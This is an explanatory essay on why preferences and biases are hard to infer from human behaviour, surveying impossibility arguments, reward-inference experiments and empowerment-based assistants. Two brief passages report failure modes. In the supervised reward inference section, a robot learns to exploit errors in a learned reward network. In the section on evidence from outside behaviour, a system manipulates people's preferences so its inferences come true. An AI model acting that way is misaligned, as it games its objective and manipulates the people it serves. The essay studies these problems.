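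Milder versions of the rational explanation look less absurd. In a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, the computer scientist Rohin Shah discussed someone who wears a seat belt and eats a lot of cake. An observer who assumes perfect rationality can conclude that this person minds dying in a crash but doesn't mind dying from the effects of eating cake. With enough distinctions of this kind, the observer can always avoid concluding that the person made a mistake.

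### Why simplicity doesn't help

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose the shortest program for a person's policy is a million bits long. Any planner and reward function that fit the policy also give us a program for it, since applying the planner to the reward function produces the policy. If the instruction to apply it takes 100 bits, no explanation can be shorter than 999,900 bits. The absurd explanations need only the policy and a few extra instructions. If those instructions take 200 bits, each absurd explanation is at most 1,000,200 bits long, which is within 300 bits of the minimum.

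Favouring simpler explanations also doesn't help us tell any explanation from its opposite. If we reverse the sign of every reward and have the planner seek low rewards instead of high ones, the behaviour stays the same and the program is barely longer.

A standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit, so even if the absurd explanations are close to the minimum length, a reasonable explanation that was 300 bits shorter would be far more probable. The argument therefore depends heavily on step 5, which Armstrong and Mindermann present as a conjecture. They argue that a full account of someone's biases is very detailed. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods. A full account would have to include the size of this effect and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

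People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, and sometimes change their minds when they hear an argument. Choosing one of these judgments adds information that isn't in the policy. This evidence is indirect, but better evidence seems hard to get, because a precise description of the reasonable explanation would already solve the problem.

Other measures of simplicity don't obviously solve the observer's problem. If we count a program's running time as well as its length, the absurd explanations are still close to the simplest. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex rules out all three absurd explanations, but combinations of them can still meet the requirement, such as one in which the person is indifferent in half of all situations and fully rational in the rest. A programming language that encodes the right answer as a single 0 would make that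 answer the simplest, but only someone who already knew the answer could design the language.

### The audience is a further unknown

Armstrong and Mindermann don't discuss communication, but we can extend their argument to it. What a teacher does also depends on what they believe about their audience. If $O$ stands for these beliefs, the observer has to find three unknowns that satisfy

$$p(R, O) = \pi$$

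Suppose a person walks across the grass once, in view of a robot. Here are some explanations, along with what each implies for a robot that later plans a walk for this person:

| What the person wants | What they believe about the robot | Route the robot should plan |
|---|---|---|
| To walk on grass, which they enjoy | Nothing, since they aren't thinking about it | One with plenty of grass |
| To show that the grass is allowed, though they don't care for it | It is learning from them | The shortest, on grass or not |
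| To get the robot into trouble on forbidden grass | It is learning from them and trusts them | One that avoids the grass |

Seeing what the person does when they think they are alone would help if we assume that people teach only when they think someone is watching. A person who likes grass would then keep crossing it, while someone who crossed it only to teach the robot would have no reason to. But the robot controls only its own presence, and the person may believe that it is still recording them through a camera. Repetition is ambiguous too, because someone who crosses the grass five times may love grass or may think the robot learns slowly. Without an assumption about when people teach, even a complete record of what the person does in company and alone is consistent with every reward function.

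### Why a perfect prediction is not enough

Machine learning usually improves a model by making its predictions more accurate. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, an essay on the website Arbital, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues that this can't solve the problem of inferring what a person wants. His "easy" version of the problem gives the observer unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The observer only has to find a reasonable approximation of what the person wants, but Christiano thinks we have made very little progress on how to do this.

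Suppose a person leaves for the station too late and misses three trains in ten. A perfect model of this person also misses three trains in ten. To do better, a robot has to decide whether the person underestimates the journey or would rather miss some trains than wait on platforms. Both explanations predict the same departures, so the robot also needs a model of error, which Christiano calls "the main affair", to specify which parts of the person's behaviour it should discard.

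Milli and Dragan showed that a model can predict people better and still be worse at inferring their rewards. Christiano's argument goes further because it applies even to perfect predictions. He accepts that simple models of error work in narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that they will work for designing a city or running a company. A deeper theory of the brain may not help either, since the brain most likely optimises something like reproductive success, which isn't what people mean by their preferences.

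### Learning the planner

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how far a few extra assumptions could help an observer learn biases and preferences together. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. This alone doesn't rule out an anti-rational planner, so they also assumed either that the observer knows the person's rewards in some of the tasks or that the person plans almost optimally.

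They used a neural network whose layers imitate the steps of a planning calculation. When the rewards for some tasks were known, they first trained the network to predict the person's behaviour from those rewards. They then kept the network unchanged and searched for the rewards that best explained the behaviour in the other tasks. When no rewards were known, they trained the network to plan optimally on simulated data, then adjusted the network and the estimated rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

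The tests used 8,000 grids with walls and seven squares that carried rewards. The simulated people were an optimal planner and five biased ones: a naive person who gave in to temptation, a sophisticated person who avoided it, a short-sighted person, one who overestimated the chance that their moves would succeed, and one who underestimated it. Each also had a version that made noisy choices, which made 12 in total. The table shows what share of the maximum reward a perfect planner would earn by acting on the inferred rewards. It also shows how often each method correctly predicted the naive person's actions in new grids.

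| Method | Reward, average of all 12 | Reward, naive person | Actions predicted, naive person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume an optimal person | 67.0% | 86.4% | 60.1% |
| Assume a Boltzmann-rational person | 79.7% | 74.4% | 59.4% |
| Learn the planner from known rewards | 89.5% | 91.1% | 58.6% |
| Learn both, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% | 87.5% | 61.8% |
| Learn both from scratch | 2.6% | 2.6% | 71.1% |

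The method that learned both biases and preferences from scratch predicted actions best but recovered almost none of the reward, as we would expect from Christiano's argument. For the naive person, the method that recovered the most reward was the worst of the five at predicting actions.

Knowing some of the rewards helped only slightly more than assuming that people plan well. Shah told Filan that he had expected a bigger difference. Most of these simulated people did plan fairly well, which probably made the assumption look more useful than it would be with someone who plans badly.

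The neural network also planned imperfectly. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact calculation for an optimal planner, they recovered 96 per cent of the reward from the naive person, more than any method in the table. They concluded that the loss from approximate planning outweighs the benefit of learning biases. That conclusion is less clear for noisy people. When the naive person was noisy, the exact calculation recovered only 48 per cent, while the planner learned from known rewards recovered 98.5 per cent. An exact planner that allowed for noise might have narrowed the gap.

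### From behaviour straight to rewards

In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer and colleagues train a network to predict rewards directly from behaviour, without modelling the planner. The training data are many examples of behaviour together with the rewards behind it. One part of the network summarises the behaviour, and another uses this summary to predict the reward of any situation. The situations labelled with rewards in the training data don't have to appear in the behaviour.

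Suppose the training data include 1,000 people who turned left at the crossing. For 730 of them, the left café is worth 2 and the right one 1, and for the other 270 these values are reversed. When a new person turns left, the best prediction is the average, 1.73 for the left café and 1.27 for the right. A Bayesian observer using the Boltzmann formula reached the same numbers after one visit, but the network doesn't need the formula. It could learn about requests in the same way, without a model of the person being asked. If coffee was worth 2 to 950 of 1,000 people who asked a colleague for it, and nothing to the rest, a request implies an average value of 1.9.

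Schwarzer and colleagues proved that, as the number of training tasks grows, the predictions approach these averages. A robot that acts optimally on them then earns as much, on average, as the observed behaviour allows. The proof requires three main conditions:

- New behaviour must come from the same distribution as the training examples.
- The network must be able to represent the right answer, and training must find it.
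- The labelled situations must cover everywhere the robot might go.

This is compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's result because the labels contain the information that behaviour lacks.

The experiments used a simulated robot arm. Some demonstrations circled the wrong point, and some gestured towards an object's destination without picking the object up. The main tests used 1,280 training tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 labelled situations. A score of 1 means the trained robot reached the goal, and 0 means it ended no closer than it began.

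| What the robot learned from | Reaching a point | Picking up and placing an object |
|---|---|---|
| The true rewards | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Circling the wrong point, full training data | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| Circling the wrong point, 80 tasks with 100 labels each | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Gestures, full training data | – | 0.82 |

Methods that imitate demonstrations scored zero or less on the gestures and the misplaced circles. The new method coped better with consistent errors than with noise, because a demonstrator who always misses in the same way reveals the goal as precisely as an accurate one. It also scored close to the maximum on Shah and colleagues' grids, where, for every simulated person, it matched or beat the planner learned from known rewards.

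The network sometimes predicted high rewards in the wrong places when the labelled situations left gaps, and the robot learned to exploit these errors. A variant that predicted the goal's position did better with little data, scoring 0.76 on the placing task with only 80 training tasks. But this variant works only if the designer already knows what form the goal takes.

### Where the labels come from

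In both projects, the labels came from a simulator. The researchers chose the rewards and then ran a program to produce the behaviour, so no human preferences were involved. Shah told Filan that assuming known rewards was "unrealistic in practice".

Neither project tested delegation. The grids contained no helpers or audience, so an observer can't learn from them how to interpret requests or lessons. The gestures are closer to teaching, because they indicate a goal without achieving it. But the program that generated them didn't model who was watching, whereas a real teacher might point again if the robot looked the wrong way.

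Experiments with people offer one way to fill these gaps. The researchers behind the coloured-tile and mushroom experiments knew the true rewards because they had assigned them, so their recordings could train a network to recognise demonstrations and instructions. The network would learn less about bias, because assigned rewards don't create real temptations, such as the pull of the doughnut shop on someone who wants salad.

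The requirement that behaviour stay the same is harder to meet for communication than for most other behaviour. People change how they teach when they discover how a robot learns, much as the listeners in the music experiment changed their behaviour when they read what the algorithm tracked. Labels collected before a robot's release could therefore soon be wrong, and researchers would need to collect more from people who had grown used to the robot.

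### Evidence from outside the behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people constantly judge each other's preferences and mistakes, and often agree. Their result applies to people too, so people must share assumptions that they didn't learn by observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* because they include judgments about what counts as approximately rational. An observer could learn these assumptions from human judgments, but would also learn people's errors, such as underestimating how much commuters rely on habit.

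People can also say what they want, or which of their actions they regret. But speech is another kind of behaviour, so an indifferent planner, whose behaviour doesn't depend on its preferences, explains a sincere statement as well as any other action. To learn from what people say, the observer has to assume that their statements are usually sincere and accurate. This is a much weaker assumption than perfect rationality, though even the order of the questions can change people's answers about their values.

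Tasks with known rewards can reveal a bias more directly. Filan suggests paying people in lottery tickets. Two tickets give twice the chance of winning that one does, so they should be worth twice as much to someone who wants the prize. Someone who is indifferent between four tickets for certain and an even chance of ten is treating an even chance as if it were 40 per cent. Suppose the same person chooses a nearby coffee worth 1 over one across town that they get on only half of their visits. An observer who assumes they judge the odds correctly will conclude that the coffee across town is worth no more than 2. Allowing for the bias raises this limit to 2.5, provided that they misjudge their chance of getting the coffee in the same way as they misjudge lotteries.

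The observer can resolve some cases by asking a question, without any theory of bias. In the earlier café example, it overestimated the coffee's value because it didn't know that the person expected only one visit in ten to fail. If it asks how often they expect visits to fail, it can conclude only that the coffee is worth more than about 1.1, rather than more than 2. It could also ask the person on the grass whether they were showing it something.

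A robot that interacts with people can change their preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements, sees them buy the product and concludes that they like it. If a robot assigns even a small probability to someone having an easily satisfied reward function, it may gain by pushing them to behave as if they had it. To detect this, an observer needs to know what the person wanted beforehand, and inferring that was the original problem.

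Some evidence about a person's biases and preferences may come from how they reach a decision internally. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She calls, either because she wants his money and thinks she has the better cards, or because she wants to flatter him by losing and thinks his confidence means that he will win. Her reward function in the first case is the exact negative of her reward function in the second. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. With a human Alice, we would first have to work out which brain activity represents the cards.

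### Helping without inferring a reward

A robot might avoid the problem by helping people do more of whatever they might want. Myers and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, train a robot to increase a person's *empowerment*, or influence over what happens next. They measure it as

$$\mathcal{E} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, I(a^H_t;\, s^+ \mid s_t)\Big]$$

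Here $s^+$ is a future state and $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much the person's current action $a^H_t$ reveals about that state. Suppose a person in a corridor tries each of four doors equally often. If only one is unlocked, the choice of door carries 0.81 bits of information about where they end up. If the robot unlocks the rest, the choice carries 2 bits.

Under certain assumptions, more empowerment raises the guaranteed minimum of the person's average reward. But the proof assumes that the person is Boltzmann-rational, so the guarantee depends on a model of human error even though the robot doesn't use one. The proof also assumes that the possible goals are spread evenly over all states, and the average is taken across those goals, so a particular person may still lose out.

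The researchers tested their robot in a cooking game with a program that imitated human players; no real people took part. In a cramped kitchen, the pair scored 91, compared with 39 when the helper inferred rewards and 69 when it acted at random. The lead was smaller in two other kitchens, at 72 to 60 and 8.4 to 6.0. Since the helper that inferred rewards never clearly beat random actions, the results are weak evidence against inferring rewards in general.

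Empowerment can conflict with what people want. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who decide to have a child, which leaves them fewer choices of holiday. A robot that protected their options would hinder them. It would also have a reason to cancel the gym contract that a sophisticated person signs to limit their later choices. The formula also doesn't measure whether the robot understands a request correctly. A person's words have as much influence on a robot that always brings tea when asked for coffee, and coffee when asked for tea, as on one that brings the right drink.

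Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to programming assistants. They wanted to avoid clarifying questions, which interrupt people's work. Their assistant completes the predictable part of a program and stops where the programmer is likely to have a real decision to make. It learns from existing code to write the longest continuation whose combined probability stays above a threshold. For example, if the threshold is 0.5 and the next three words have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.4, it learns to write only two words, because the third would lower the combined probability to 0.34.

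In a study with 18 people, participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78 per cent of the time. They accepted its suggestions 31 per cent more often and deleted less of what they had accepted. The results show that an assistant can be useful without knowing the programmer's goal. But an assistant trained this way could complete a common mistake, because predictable continuations aren't always desirable.

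Helping one person can also reduce what others are able to do. For example, an assistant that keeps booking meeting rooms for a manager leaves fewer for everyone else. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated a user, a bystander and an assistant that increased only the user's empowerment. Depending on the conditions, the bystander lost influence in 27 to 96 per cent of the randomly generated grids, compared with a reference assistant. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes increasing a fair total of everyone's power, based on goals they might have. The designer then doesn't need to infer each person's actual goals but must decide how much weight to give each person's options.
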